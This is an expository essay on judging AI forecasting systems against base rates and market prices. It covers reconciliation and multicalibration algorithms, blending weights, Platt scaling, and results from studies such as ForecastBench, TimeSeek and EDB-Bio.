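1. Choose ε, the largest difference between two forecasts that still counts as agreement, and α, the smallest share of questions worth correcting.
2. Find the questions on which the forecasts differ by more than ε. If they make up less than α of all questions, stop.
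3. Split them into two groups according to which forecaster gave the higher number.
4. For each group and each forecaster, find the gap between the average forecast and the outcome rate. Square the gap and multiply it by the group's share of all questions.
5. Take the combination with the largest result and shift that forecaster's forecasts for the whole group by the gap, rounded to a fine grid.
6. Return to step 2.

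Shifting a group's forecasts by the full gap lowers the forecaster's Brier score by the gap squared times the group's share of the questions. This is the quantity from step 4, so the algorithm always makes the available correction that lowers the score most.

It also can't go on for long. Until it stops, the disagreements cover at least α of the questions, so one of the two groups covers at least α/2. In that group the average forecasts are more than ε apart, so at least one of them is ε/2 or more from the outcome rate. The best correction therefore lowers a Brier score by at least (α/2) × (ε/2)² = αε²/8, or αε²/16 after allowing for the rounding. If the two forecasters start with Brier scores of B₁ and B₂, and since no score can fall below zero:

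number of rounds ≤ 16(B₁ + B₂) ÷ (αε²)

Here is the algorithm in the half-informed case, with ε at 4 percentage points and α at 5%, ignoring the rounding. In rounds 1 and 3 the two forecasters are equally wrong, so the algorithm could correct either one first.

| Round | Forecaster corrected | Questions | Correction | Its Brier score afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model | 250 | 50% → 35% | 0.1544 |
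| 2 | Baseline | 250 | 20% → 35% | 0.1544 |
| 3 | Model | 750 | 10% → 15% | 0.1525 |
| 4 | Baseline | 750 | 20% → 15% | 0.1525 |

Both forecasters end up at 35% and 15%, the same as the best blend. The algorithm takes two rounds in each case, correcting only the baseline in the informed case and only the model in the uninformed case. The list of corrections is useful even to an evaluator who doesn't plan to use the corrected forecasts, because it shows which forecaster was wrong, on which questions, and by how much.

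The bound for the half-informed case is 64,000 rounds, far more than the four it takes. Behzad, Casacuberta and colleagues (2025), in *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice*, found a similar gap when they ran the algorithm 4,517 times on standard datasets covering topics such as income, credit and reoffending. They paired statistical models with similar accuracy whose predictions differed by more than 20 points on at least 5% of cases. The algorithm finished in one to seven rounds, while the bounds ranged from 344 to 5,256. In nearly every run, no disagreements of that size remained on cases held back for testing.

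The algorithm needs outcomes that neither forecaster has already learned from, possibly many of them. A rough calculation in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale* (Roth and Tolbert, 2025) gives about 34,000 cases for agreement within five points on 95% of questions. That estimate is meant to cover any pair of forecasters, however complicated their disagreements. An evaluator with 1,000 questions can still test a 30-point gap on 250 of them, but shouldn't expect to settle many small disagreements.

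### Calibration in many groups at once

The correction in step 5 comes from research on multicalibration, which Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced in 2018. A forecaster is multicalibrated for a list of groups if its average forecast is close to the outcome rate in every group. The groups can overlap, so a question about sport that settles within a month and has a forecast above 40% could belong to three of them.

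To make a forecaster multicalibrated, an evaluator finds a group in which the average forecast is wrong, shifts the forecasts there, and repeats this until no group on the list needs correcting. Each shift improves the Brier score, for the same reason as in Reconcile. The evaluator can therefore use several reference classes together, for example by requiring the forecasts to match both the rate for sports questions and the rate for questions that settle within a month, rather than choosing one.

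Two forecasters can meet all these requirements, matching the outcome rate in every group on the list, and still disagree widely on individual questions. Reconcile deals with this by adding to the list the groups of questions on which they disagree.

An evaluator often has more than two forecasts to compare, such as those from a model, a crowd and several base rates. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) points out that Reconcile handles only two at a time, and the order of the pairs can affect the result. On one income dataset, Behzad and colleagues got a final error of 0.155 with one order and 0.146 with another.

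Roth and colleagues propose attaching a stored set of outcomes to a model so that anyone can challenge the model by naming a group of cases. If the group is large enough and the model's average forecast for it is clearly wrong, the forecasts for that group change. Otherwise the model stays as it is. With safeguards against overfitting, the same outcomes can be used to test a very large number of challenges. A critic of a base rate would then have to name the questions on which it fails, and anyone could check that claim against the outcomes.

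### Why scale helps with the reference class problem

Roth and Tolbert argue that these methods ease the reference class problem for forecasters who answer many questions, but not for those who answer only one. On a single question, one forecaster may say 20% and another 50%, each relying on a reasonable class of past cases. Whether or not the event happens, the outcome won't refute either forecast.

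When two forecasters disagree substantially on hundreds of questions, the questions they disagree on form a large reference class. The evaluator can measure how often events in that class happen, and with enough data, the result will count against at least one of the forecasters and show that its forecasts can be improved.

The problem remains for each individual question. After reconciliation, 35% is a well-supported rate for the group of 250, but the group might mix events with a 60% chance and events with a 10% chance. Roth and Tolbert also reject the idea that neural networks avoid the problem by learning from very detailed descriptions of each case. Equally accurate networks often give different predictions for the same case, which would be strange if they had found the one correct reference class for it.

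*A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) goes further and argues that the reference class problem is not a problem. Even if that is philosophically right, Roth and Tolbert's argument still helps an evaluator decide which of two forecasts to act on when there are many such questions.

### Objections to reconciliation

Forecasters can agree and still be wrong. Roth and colleagues emphasise this with an example about rain. In one world, every day has a 50% chance of rain. In another, God chose half the days at random before time began, and it always rains on those days and never on the others. Weather records alone can't distinguish the two worlds. If two forecasters both say 50% every day, the algorithm stops immediately, even if a third could have predicted the rain perfectly. A model that agrees with the base rate may therefore lack information that would improve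 its forecasts, and a test based on disagreement won't detect this.

Another objection is that agreement about most people doesn't help someone about whom the models disagree. Roth and colleagues imagine two models that agree on 99% of people, with Kasey in the other 1%. They answer that few people are in his position, so an institution can send such cases to a panel of experts or give them the benefit of the doubt. This is a sensible way to allocate effort, although it doesn't produce the right probability for Kasey. An evaluator could do the same with the questions on which a model and a baseline still disagree.

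The corrections can also lead to worse decisions, as *Reconciling Model Multiplicity for Downstream Decision Making* (Du, Ngo and Wu, 2024) shows. In one case their proof allows, a hospital treats patients when the forecast chance of a disease is above 50%. Half of its patients are of a type that never has the disease, and half are of a type that always has it.

| Patients | True chance | Model A | Model B | Model A after correction |
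|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy type | 0% | 40% | 60% | 60% |
| Sick type | 100% | 20% | 40% | 40% |

Model B's forecasts are higher for both types and average 50%, which matches the overall disease rate, so the algorithm keeps them unchanged and raises model A's by 20 points. The models now agree completely, and model A's Brier score has improved from 0.40 to 0.36. But before the adjustment, a hospital using model A treated nobody, which was wrong only for the sick patients. Now it treats only the healthy patients, which is wrong for everyone.

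The algorithm changes every forecast in a group by the same amount, which in this example is right only on average. Du and colleagues propose a method that also corrects the forecasts within each group of cases that would lead to the same decision. An evaluator can apply the same idea to any forecast that triggers an action, by checking how often the event happens when the forecast is above the threshold. In this example, none of the patients with a forecast of 60% has the disease, so the check would expose the problem.

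Simpler methods sometimes forecast better than reconciliation. Behzad and colleagues combined collections of models by reconciling them one after another. Across their datasets, this gave an error 0.012 lower than using a randomly chosen model. But on the crime data, where the models predicted a number instead of a yes-or-no outcome, the plain average of their predictions beat reconciliation by 0.13. The researchers suggest that shifting a whole group of predictions may have pushed some past the correct value.

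The most serious difficulty in evaluating forecasts about world events is probably that the questions change. The guarantees assume that past and future cases are independent draws from the same population. That may be reasonable for patients at one hospital, but next year's questions about elections and wars will differ from this year's, and a single event can settle dozens of them at once. A correction that lowers the model's forecast from 50% to 35% may reflect a lasting tendency to exaggerate, or one unusual year. To get some idea of which, the evaluator can fit the slope and the corrections to the earlier questions and score them on the later ones.

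## What comparisons with market prices have found

A market price is usually harder to beat than a historical frequency because it can reflect current news as well as past cases. On 27 June 2025, for example, Elon Musk announced that Grok 4, his company's next AI model, would come out just after 4 July. Alur and colleagues show that the prediction market price on Grok 4's release by the end of the year then jumped to between 95% and 99%. A model that read the announcement and forecast 97% would have been close to the market price, though it might have been far from the base rate for product launches.

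An informative departure from a market price is stronger evidence of private knowledge than one from a historical frequency. A model can often improve on a historical frequency just by reading the news. To improve on a current price, it needs information that traders lacked or ignored, or better reasoning about information they had. Traders can also profit by correcting a clearly wrong price, although fees may make small errors not worth correcting.

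AI models have mostly scored worse than market prices. But a model that scores worse than a baseline can still improve on it when the two forecasts are combined, so evaluators have to look at how the model's forecasts depart from the baseline as well as at the scores.

### A system that lost to the market but improved on it

Alur and colleagues tested their system, the AIA Forecaster, on 322 prediction markets on politics, economics and technology that settled in April and May 2025. Each market had been open for at least a week, and traders had exchanged at least 5,000 contracts on it. The system forecast each market at five dates, for a total of 1,610 forecasts. Its Brier score was 0.126, compared with 0.111 for the market.

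The researchers then looked for the weighted average of the two forecasts that gave the lowest Brier score. The best weight on the system was 0.33 (95% interval 0.12 to 0.47), and the blend scored 0.106, better than either forecast alone. To avoid overstating the blend's accuracy, they scored each blended forecast with weights estimated from the rest of the data.

Because the two weights add up to one, the weight on the system is the slope on the departure, β. The identity that links β to the Brier scores can therefore be used to check the result. The paper doesn't include this calculation, which needs only its published figures:

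0.1106 − 0.1258 = (2 × 0.33 − 1) × mean d², so mean d² ≈ 0.045

gain from the best blend = 0.33² × 0.045 ≈ 0.005

expected score of the blend = 0.1106 − 0.005 ≈ 0.106

This matches the reported score. It also shows that the system's forecasts typically differed from the market price by about 21 percentage points (the square root of 0.045), and that, on average, outcomes justified only a third of that difference. If the price was 40% and the system's forecast was 70%, the best estimate from this record would be about 50%.

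The five forecasts on each market share one outcome, so the weight's interval is too narrow if the researchers resampled individual forecasts instead of whole markets.

Leakage is another concern because this backtest allowed search. gpt-oss-120b exploited leaks on these same questions, though the main system used a different model, OpenAI's o3. For leakage alone to produce a weight of 0.33, leaks would have had to reveal the outcomes of about 13% of the questions, assuming those were typical of the set (0.33 × 0.045 ÷ 0.111). The researchers estimated that about 1.65% of search results contained leaks. The true share may be nearer 3%, but many leaks don't reveal the answer. Each question involves several searches, so leakage could explain part of the weight, but probably not all.

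### Which departures from the price have won

Some departures may deserve more trust than others, but a single weight treats them all alike. *TimeSeek* (Lee, Mostafa and Shastri, 2026) examines how models' performance changes with the age of a market and the certainty of its price. The researchers tested ten models on 150 Kalshi markets, with 30 each from politics, sports, economics, science and technology, and finance. The models made 15,000 forecasts in total, at five points in each market's life, with and without web search. The researchers did not show the models the prices.

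The table gives Brier skill scores for forecasts made with search. The baseline is the market price at the time of the forecast, so a positive score means the model was more accurate than the market.

| Share of the market's life elapsed | Claude Opus 4.5 | Kimi-k2.5 | GPT-5.2 | Models that beat the price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | +0.167 | +0.118 | +0.085 | 4 of 10 |
| 25% | +0.059 | −0.022 | −0.095 | 1 of 10 |
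| 50% | −0.136 | −0.311 | −0.344 | None |
| 75% | −0.165 | −0.579 | −0.595 | None |
| 99% | −0.829 | −0.942 | −0.960 | None |

The last row may make the models look worse than they were. Prices are usually close to the outcome just before a market closes, so even a small gap in Brier scores can produce a large negative skill score. Still, the models did best against new markets and fell behind as the markets aged.

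Lee and colleagues suggest that early prices are based on few trades and may not yet include all the public information. GPT-5.2's results fit this explanation. It beat the earliest prices by more without search (+0.125) than with it (+0.085), so its advantage didn't depend on recent news. Claude beat them only with search and was slightly behind without it (−0.022).

The researchers also grouped the forecasts by how close the price was to 50%. They then picked out the 303 of 750 forecasts on which Claude differed from the price by more than 20 points.

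| Market price | Claude's skill score on all forecasts | Departures of more than 20 points | Share of those that Claude won |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40–60% (toss-ups) | +0.301 | 68 | 80.9% |
| 30–40% or 60–70% | +0.074 | 52 | 65.4% |
| 10–30% or 70–90% | −0.188 | 102 | Not reported |
| Below 10% or above 90% | −0.692 | 81 | 19.8% |

On toss-ups, Claude's large departures from the market price were very informative. Winning presumably means being closer to the outcome, so the higher probability wins if the event happens. If the prices had been right, Claude would have won between 40% and 60% of the time.

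The paper reports no confidence intervals, and the 68 forecasts include repeats on the same markets. Even if they held only as much information as 25 independent forecasts, the margin of error would be about 15 percentage points, and the low end of the range for Claude's win rate would still be above 60%.

A forecaster can beat the market on most questions and still score worse overall, because a few large errors can outweigh many small wins. The AIA Forecaster had a win rate of 77% against the market on the 1,610 questions but a worse Brier score. Claude's large departures on toss-ups beat the market on both measures, with a Brier score about half the market's.

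Claude's departures on near-certain markets probably contained some information, even though its forecast beat the price only 19.8% of the time. When a price is below 10% or above 90%, a 20-point departure can only be towards the middle, so Claude's forecast beats the price only when the outcome that traders considered unlikely happens. If the prices were calibrated, that would happen less than 10% of the time, or at most about eight times in 81, but it happened 16 times.

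Claude departed much too far from the market price. If the market typically gave the unlikely outcome 5%, the skill score of −0.720 for these 81 forecasts implies that Claude gave it roughly 59%, when the right figure was about 20%. The best blend of the two forecasts would then have put a little over a quarter of the weight on Claude's. This estimate is rough, and the 16 wins could come from just a few markets, but it shows why an evaluator shouldn't dismiss a model's departures just because most of them lose.

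The same reasoning applies to the whole test. Claude's overall skill score was −0.068, slightly worse than the market. With 303 departures of more than 20 points, the mean squared departure was at least 0.016. The identity therefore gives a positive β unless the prices had a Brier score of about 0.24 or higher, which is almost as bad as always forecasting 50% and very unlikely when a third of the prices were near certain. A blend of Claude's forecasts and the market prices would almost certainly have beaten the market on these questions, but the researchers tested only blends of models with each other.

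TimeSeek was also a backtest, and its search tool relied on a date filter, which lets many leaks through. Widespread leakage seems unlikely, because it would also have helped the models just before the markets closed, when all ten did much worse than the market price. A few leaked outcomes could still have contributed to the models' wins on toss-ups.

### When the model has already seen the price

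Some tests include the market price in the prompt. The price is then both an input to the forecast and the natural baseline for judging it, and a model can get a good score by copying the price.

Alur and colleagues measured how much a price helps on 76 questions from ForecastBench, a live test that Karger, Chen and colleagues introduced in *ForecastBench* (2024). Some of its questions come from datasets, and others from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. The 76 were market questions, and the price alone had a Brier score of 0.096 on them.

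| | Without the price | With the price |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 0.116 | 0.103 |
| Search | 0.085 | 0.075 |

Seeing the price improved the forecasts in both rows. But without search, the model that saw the price still did worse than it would have by copying the price.

When the researchers blended the system's forecasts with the market price on these questions, the best weight on the system was 0.87 (95% interval 0.42 to 1.00). The blend scored 0.079, worse than the system's own 0.075. They conclude that the price added no information to the system's forecasts. However, the 0.075 came from the run that had seen the price, so the blend seems to have added the price to a forecast that already used it. The price probably did contain useful information, since giving it to the system improved the score from 0.085 to 0.075.

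The 76 questions are also too few to firmly establish that the system beat the price. A forecaster beats a baseline only if β is above one half, and the interval for β extends below that. The price may also have been old. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger report in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that the prices in ForecastBench's prompts are typically from ten days before the forecasts are due. If Alur and colleagues used those prices, some of the system's advantage may come from later news.

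### The score for copying the price

The pseudonymous forum post Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, used ForecastBench's public data and code to work out what score a forecaster would get on its market questions by copying the price. The main leaderboard subtracts the market's Brier score from the forecaster's, then adds back a constant C, the market's average Brier score across all questions. This adjusts for the difficulty of the questions. It then converts the result to an index on which higher is better:

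index = 100 × (1 − √(forecaster's Brier score − market's Brier score + C))

The benchmark's documents support this account. Bastani and colleagues confirm that the market's Brier score determines the difficulty of market questions. In *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds define the index as one minus the square root of the Brier score. They originally described the index as strictly proper but later corrected this. But the incentive to misstate a probability is very small on hundreds of independent questions.

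A forecaster that matches the market price on every question has a difference of zero, so its index depends only on C. In August 2026, C was 0.0769, which gives a score of 72.26. But Dominus found that the code uses the market price on the day forecasts are due, while the prompt contains an older price. On the 3,175 questions with both prices, the newer price had a Brier score of 0.0767 and the older one 0.0843. A forecaster that copied the older price, adding nothing to what the prompt contains, would therefore score 70.93.

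| Forecast | Index | Equivalent Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | 50 | 0.25 |
| ForecastBench's own model runs, without the price (median) | 51.5 | 0.235 |
| ForecastBench's own model runs, with the price (median) | 68.1 | 0.102 |
| Copy of the price in the prompt | 70.93 | 0.085 |
| Copy of the price on the due date | 72.26 | 0.077 |
| Cassi, the top AI system discussed in the post | 76.6 | 0.055 |

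The second and third rows come from an experiment in which ForecastBench runs some models twice on the same questions, once with the price in the prompt and once without. Across 30 such pairs, including the price improved the index by a median of 15.66 points, and it helped in 29 of them. Yet the typical run with the price still scored lower than a copy of the price would have. Most of the 68.1 came from the prompt, and the models' departures from the price lowered it, so that score alone could make the models look better at forecasting than they are.

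Dominus tested 527 entries with at least 50 settled market questions each. With so many tests, some entries will appear to beat the market by luck, so Dominus applied a correction that limits the expected share of false discoveries to 5%. After correction, 442 entries were significantly worse than the market price and none was significantly better.

The post says these entries lost to the price in their prompts, but according to its description of the scoring, the test compared them with the newer price. A forecaster that copied the price in its prompt would also have tended to lose to the newer one, so the count of 442 probably overstates how many entries did worse than the price they saw. Comparing the published scores with 70.93, the score for copying the price in the prompt, avoids this problem. Of the 273 entries on the leaderboard, 204 (75%) scored no better than that, though this count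 doesn't account for differences due to chance.

Cassi came closest to beating the newer price, with a Brier score 0.022 better (95% interval 0.006 to 0.040). Dominus argues that this result doesn't need the correction for multiple tests because the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* had named Cassi in July, before the analysis. But the institute, which runs the benchmark, named Cassi because it ranked highly on the same leaderboard, so the test reused much of the evidence behind that choice. A test on questions that settled after the July announcement would be fairer.

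### Copying the price and adding to it

Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices in its prompts. The model gave exactly the market price on 26 of 122 questions, and its median difference from the price was half a percentage point. A model that follows prices this closely can rank highly even if its forecasts reveal little about any information it has beyond those prices.

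A model with search can look up and copy the market price even when the prompt leaves it out. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* describes a *Financial Times* test in which an AI system forecast US interest-rate decisions about as well as the market did. According to the system's explanation of one forecast, it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers." Good Judgment sells human forecasts and so has an interest in the comparison, but the example shows how a system can match the market without any private knowledge.

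A model's forecast can closely match a market price without being copied from it, since two good forecasters may reach the same number independently. A better test is whether the model's forecast improves predictions that already use the price. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), a preprint by Vaticinus Research, a developer of forecasting systems, applied this test to 25 rounds of ForecastBench, from July 2024 to May 2026. For each model version, it fitted one logistic regression that predicted outcomes from the price alone and another that used both the price and the model's forecast, then compared how well they fitted the outcomes.

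Adding another forecast to such a regression never worsens the fit, and usually improves it slightly even if the forecast is pure noise. With N questions, noise adds about 1/(2N) natural-log units per question on average, so the preprint subtracts that amount. The remaining gain averaged 0.0012 units, or about 0.002 bits, per question, and newer models did no better than older ones. The informed model in the running example gains 0.12 bits over its base rate, about 70 times as much as that average.

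The preprint also examined 46 pairs of runs with and without the market price. Including the price improved the Brier score for all 17 underlying models, by a median of 0.033, but the information their forecasts added to the price stayed close to zero, so the improvement came from the price itself.

Research is a plausible explanation for why these results seem to conflict with the AIA Forecaster's weight of 0.33. Unlike the AIA Forecaster, most of the models in the preprint had no search tool, so they had little chance of learning anything that traders didn't know. The evidence for this explanation is still weak. ForecastBench entries from outside teams, many of which also do research, added about 0.006 bits on average, but this advantage almost disappeared when the preprint left out the best round.

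### When to trust a departure from the price

In Dominus's analysis, as in TimeSeek, forecasters did best relative to the market when the price was near 50%. Part of this pattern would appear even if the forecasters knew nothing. A forecaster that always says 50% ties with a market price of 50% and does much worse than an accurate price of 5%. A smaller loss to the market on toss-ups is therefore not evidence of knowledge. Claude's results are more persuasive because it beat the price on toss-ups, as did six of the other nine models.

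An evaluator can use this pattern by estimating β separately for uncertain and near-certain prices, if each group has enough questions. A single weight would probably be too low for the model's departures on toss-ups and too high for those on near-certain questions. About half of ForecastBench's market questions have prices within five points of 0% or 100%, so an average over all its questions is weak evidence about toss-ups.

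How models compare with the market also depends on the subject. In TimeSeek, Claude had skill scores of +0.294 on sports and +0.163 on economics, but −0.379 on politics and −0.609 on finance. All ten models did worse than the price on politics and finance. Search didn't always help. GPT-5.2 almost matched the market on politics without it (−0.005) but did much worse with it (−0.484). Each subject had only 30 markets, so an evaluator should treat these results as hypotheses to test on new questions.

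A departure from a thinly traded price is weaker evidence of private knowledge. Half of TimeSeek's markets had a total trading volume of about $35,000 or less, and a price soon after opening could reflect only a small part of that. A model that beats such a price may have used only public information. Both tests set low minimums for trading volume ($5,000 in TimeSeek and 5,000 contracts for the AIA Forecaster), so the AIA Forecaster's result may have the same weakness. An evaluator should record the volume traded by the forecast date alongside the price and check whether the model keeps its advantage in busier markets.

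These weights may not hold for new models, so each one needs a fresh comparison with current prices, even if an older model earned a weight of a third. The AIA Forecaster's main tests used a 2025 model, and TimeSeek's versions of Claude and GPT also date from 2025. Developers have since released stronger models, whose forecasts may contain more information that prices lack. But traders can use those models too, and prices may come to include much of that information. Alur and colleagues warn that widely available AI forecasters could make financial markets harder to predict.

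## Separating missing knowledge from badly stated knowledge

A model that scores worse than a market price or a base rate may have no information to add, or, like the half-informed model, it may have useful information but give the wrong probabilities. An evaluator with enough settled questions can correct the probabilities with little effort, but the correction can't add information that the forecasts don't contain.

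### Testing the ranking and the numbers separately

The usual measure of discrimination is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the probability that the model gave a higher forecast to a randomly chosen event that happened than to a randomly chosen event that didn't, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. In the running example, the AUROC is 0.73 in the informed case, 0.62 in the half-informed case and 0.5 in the uninformed case.

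The AUROC depends only on the order of the forecasts. A model that said 5% and 1% where the informed model says 50% and 10% would have the same AUROC of 0.73, but its Brier score would be 0.187, well behind the base rate's 0.16. To find out whether a poor score hides useful knowledge, the evaluator can do the following:

1. Calculate the AUROC of the model and of the baseline on the same questions. A constant baseline always gets 0.5, but a market price may do much better.
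2. Split the settled questions into two halves, keeping questions about the same event together.
3. Use one half to fit a rule that converts the model's stated probabilities into ones that match the outcomes.
4. Apply the rule to the other half, then swap the halves and repeat, so that every question gets a forecast from a rule fitted without its outcome.
5. Recalibrate the baseline in the same way and compare the two scores.

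If the recalibrated model beats the recalibrated baseline, the model's original forecasts already contained the knowledge. The baseline needs recalibrating too because fitting the rule also adjusts forecasts to how often events happen in the test, and the original baseline may have had that rate wrong.

In the running example, ideal recalibration gives the same scores as the best blend with the base rate, so the half-informed model beats the base rate by 0.0075 and the uninformed model only matches it. Fitting the recalibration rule on 500 questions instead of an unlimited number worsens the scores by about 0.0007, which is small compared with that gain.

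### Platt scaling and extremizing

The most common recalibration rule is Platt scaling, which works in log-odds:

log-odds(new) = a × log-odds(stated) + b

The number a stretches or shrinks the forecasts, and b moves them all up or down. The evaluator picks the values of a and b that give the best log score on the fitting half. If a is positive, the forecasts stay in the same order, so the AUROC doesn't change.

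For the half-informed model, a is about 0.51 and b is about −0.62. A forecast of 50% (log-odds 0) becomes 35% (log-odds −0.62), and a forecast of 10% (log-odds −2.20) becomes 15% (log-odds −1.74).

If a is above 1, the rule pushes forecasts away from 50%, which is called extremizing. With a = 2 and b = 0, it squares the odds, so a forecast of 60% (odds of 1.5) becomes 69% (odds of 2.25). A forecast of 80% becomes 94%, and 20% becomes 6%.

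Alur and colleagues used Platt scaling in the AIA Forecaster because language models tended to hedge towards 50%. They describe models giving about 60% to events with a true chance of 85%, and 95% to events that were certain, in case something unexpected happened. They suspect the hedging comes from training on human ratings of the models' answers. Turning 60% into 85% with b = 0 would require a = 4.3, which would also turn 70% into 97%. An evaluator should therefore estimate a from many outcomes rather than a few striking examples.

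When the base rate is low, hedging can look like private knowledge. Suppose a model has no information beyond a base rate of 20% but halves its log-odds before answering. Its forecast will be 33%, 13 points above the base rate. Extremizing would fix this model but would make an overconfident one worse. For example, squaring the half-informed model's odds doesn't change its 50% forecasts but turns its 10% forecasts into 1%, which worsens its Brier score from 0.16 to 0.172.

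Using a single a and b also assumes that the model makes the same kind of error everywhere. Kevin Murphy (not the meteorologist who decomposed the Brier score) addresses this problem in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026), using a search-based system called BLF. BLF answers ForecastBench questions from nine sources, whose base rates differ enormously. In the benchmark's past data, questions about whether a new vaccine would appear almost never settled "yes", compared with 99% of questions about swimming world records and 58% of those about share prices.

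BLF deals with these differences both before and after the model forecasts. The prompt includes the historical frequency for the type of question, or the crowd's forecast if there is one. Afterwards, a version of Platt scaling adds a separate offset for each source:

log-odds(new) = a × log-odds(stated) + b + offset for the source

With a = 1 and b = 0, an offset of −1 would turn 30% into 14%. The fitting procedure penalises large offsets, so the correction for a source with few settled questions stays close to the common rule. This is the same compromise as blending a narrow reference class with a broad one.

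The gains from calibration were small. With Gemini-3.1-Pro, Murphy found no overall improvement distinguishable from chance. In preliminary runs with Kimi K2.5, a weaker starting point, the version with offsets raised the ForecastBench index by 1.8 points when the model had no crowd forecast and by 1.0 when it had one, compared with 1.5 and 0.7 for ordinary Platt scaling. These figures may be slightly optimistic, because the data used for fitting could include the same question at other dates.

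Putting the historical frequency in the prompt also made little difference to BLF, which found better data by searching. On the dataset questions, the frequencies alone scored 58.3 on the index, compared with 62.7 for the full system. Corrections for skewed base rates probably help most when the model can't find the base rate itself.

### Good rankings with worse scores than a constant 50%

EDB-Bio, the biology benchmark by Igoe and colleagues, contains a clear case of a bad score despite relevant knowledge. Its 96,000 questions cover three fields: how drugs change gene activity in cancer cells, which genes those cells need to survive, and which genetic variants are associated with which traits. Each question states a hypothesis, such as that a particular drug lowers the activity of a particular gene in one type of cell. The model receives up to 16 results from related experiments and gives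 the probability that a held-back result supports the hypothesis.

The researchers tested GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Opus 5 in July 2026 on 6,000 questions. They also trained an open model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, on other questions from the benchmark and called the trained versions Ibis0. The table includes two Ibis0 versions, one that gives a probability in words and one that outputs a number instead of text.

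| Forecaster | AUROC | Brier score as stated | Brier score after Platt scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant 50% | 0.5 | 0.250 | – |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.737 | 0.288 | 0.206 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.752 | 0.277 | 0.200 |
| Qwen3, answering without reasoning | 0.661 | 0.334 | 0.232 |
| Ibis0, answering without reasoning | 0.773 | 0.193 | 0.192 |
| Ibis0, numerical output | 0.820 | 0.177 | 0.171 |

GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude ranked the hypotheses about as well as the informed model ranks its questions, yet both scored worse than a constant forecast of 50%. In Murphy's decomposition, Claude's calibration error of 0.079 exceeded its resolution of 0.050. The researchers then fitted Platt scaling on half of each field's questions and scored it on the other half. Both models now easily beat the constant forecast, while their AUROCs changed by less than 0.001, so they already had useful knowledge but had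 stated it badly.

Most of the error came from the forecasts being too low overall. The test's artificial 50:50 base rate may explain part of this. In the original data, only about 9% of the drug measurements were significant, and cells depended on the gene in 9.7% of gene–cell pairs, so low forecasts would often have been sensible. Claude did much better on genetic variants, where the source is a catalogue of mostly positive findings. Without recalibration, it scored 0.202 on variants, compared with 0.338 on drugs and 0.292 on gene dependency.

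When the researchers told the models to start from the correct prior of 50%, calibration improved modestly but the rankings got worse. This suggests that the wrong prior was not the whole problem. A model may not apply a stated prior consistently, so an evaluator who gives it one should check the AUROC before and after. Platt scaling doesn't change the ranking, but it needs resolved questions from the same field.

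Training improved both Qwen3's calibration and its discrimination. The researchers rewarded the model with 1 minus the squared error of its forecast, a version of the Brier score. Its Brier score, where lower is better, fell from 0.334 to 0.193. Platt scaling of the untrained model reached 0.232, so better calibration could account for almost three-quarters of the improvement, and the rest required better discrimination. The training data contained the held-back results for some test questions, including 53% of those on genetic variants. Removing all such questions changed the trained models' average Brier scores by at most 0.005, so memorisation explains little of the gain.

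#### Calibration transferred between fields but discrimination did not

Igoe and colleagues trained the numerical version of Ibis0 on two fields and tested it on the third to see what carries over to a new field. They compared its improvement over untrained Qwen3 with the improvement of a version trained on all three fields.

| Field left out of training | Share of the calibration improvement kept | Share of the resolution improvement kept | Brier score |
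|---|---|---|---|
| Drug effects | 86% | 10% | 0.254 |
| Gene dependency | 64% | 0% | 0.234 |
| Genetic variants | 58% | −7% | 0.299 |

The models learned roughly how high their forecasts should be in the new field, but almost nothing about which hypotheses were true. In two of the three fields, they still scored worse than a constant forecast of 50%.

Even the transfer of calibration may depend on the test's design. All three fields have the same 50:50 base rate, so a model can improve its calibration in a new field just by keeping its forecasts centred on 50%. The researchers acknowledge this possibility. A field with a base rate of 10% would be a harder test. An evaluator who has found private knowledge on one subject should measure the AUROC again before trusting the model on another, however well calibrated it looks.

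### Checking how far evidence moves a forecast

Because the researchers could reveal EDB-Bio's evidence one result at a time, they could also check each change in a model's forecast. They used a slope test like the one for departures from a baseline, but measured each departure from the model's previous forecast.

Each change in a forecast implies a likelihood ratio. The researchers grouped changes by this ratio, compared cases where the model started from similar forecasts, and checked whether the odds that the hypothesis was true differed by as much as the changes implied. As before, a slope below 1 means the model overreacts.

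Every model had a slope below 1. For Qwen3 answering without reasoning, the slope was 0.13, so when the model multiplied its odds by 4, the outcomes supported multiplying them by only about 1.2 (4 to the power 0.13). Training raised the slope to 0.89, and GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude were in between. The numerical version of Ibis0 had the best Brier score but a slope of 0.41, so a model can make good forecasts overall while giving individual pieces of evidence the wrong weight.

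Random variation exaggerates this effect for models that state probabilities in words. If a model's answer changes slightly each time it is asked, some of its apparent updates are unrelated to the evidence, which pulls the slope towards zero. The numerical version gives the same answer every time, so random variation doesn't affect its slope of 0.41.

Murphy also found that updates needed shrinking when he applied Bayes' rule explicitly. For each search result, Gemini-3-Flash rated how typical the text would be if the event were going to happen and if it were not. He turned the ratings into likelihood ratios and added up their logarithms. The best version multiplied each logarithm by 0.35. Shrinking probably helped partly because search results often repeat the same news, so treating them as independent counts it several times. He chose the 0.35 on the same 80 questions he used for scoring,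 so it's only a rough guide. Even with this adjustment, the explicit method scored 65.7 on the index, against 70.4 when the model stated its updated probability directly.

#### A game with a known correct answer

Nobody knows the true probabilities of real events, so an evaluator can only compare forecasts with outcomes. In a card game, the deck fixes the base rates and a computer can calculate the correct belief. Ilanyan and Jain, in *Miscalibrated Belief Updates in LLM Agents under Strategic Uncertainty*, used two-player poker to test Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from 2024. They compared 1,084 of its stated beliefs with two calculations, one based on the cards alone and one that also took the opponent's actions into account.

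The model gave "trash" hands a probability of 17%, when the correct figure was 66%. This is base-rate neglect, because most poker hands are weak. The reference class is usually open to dispute in such cases, but it isn't here.

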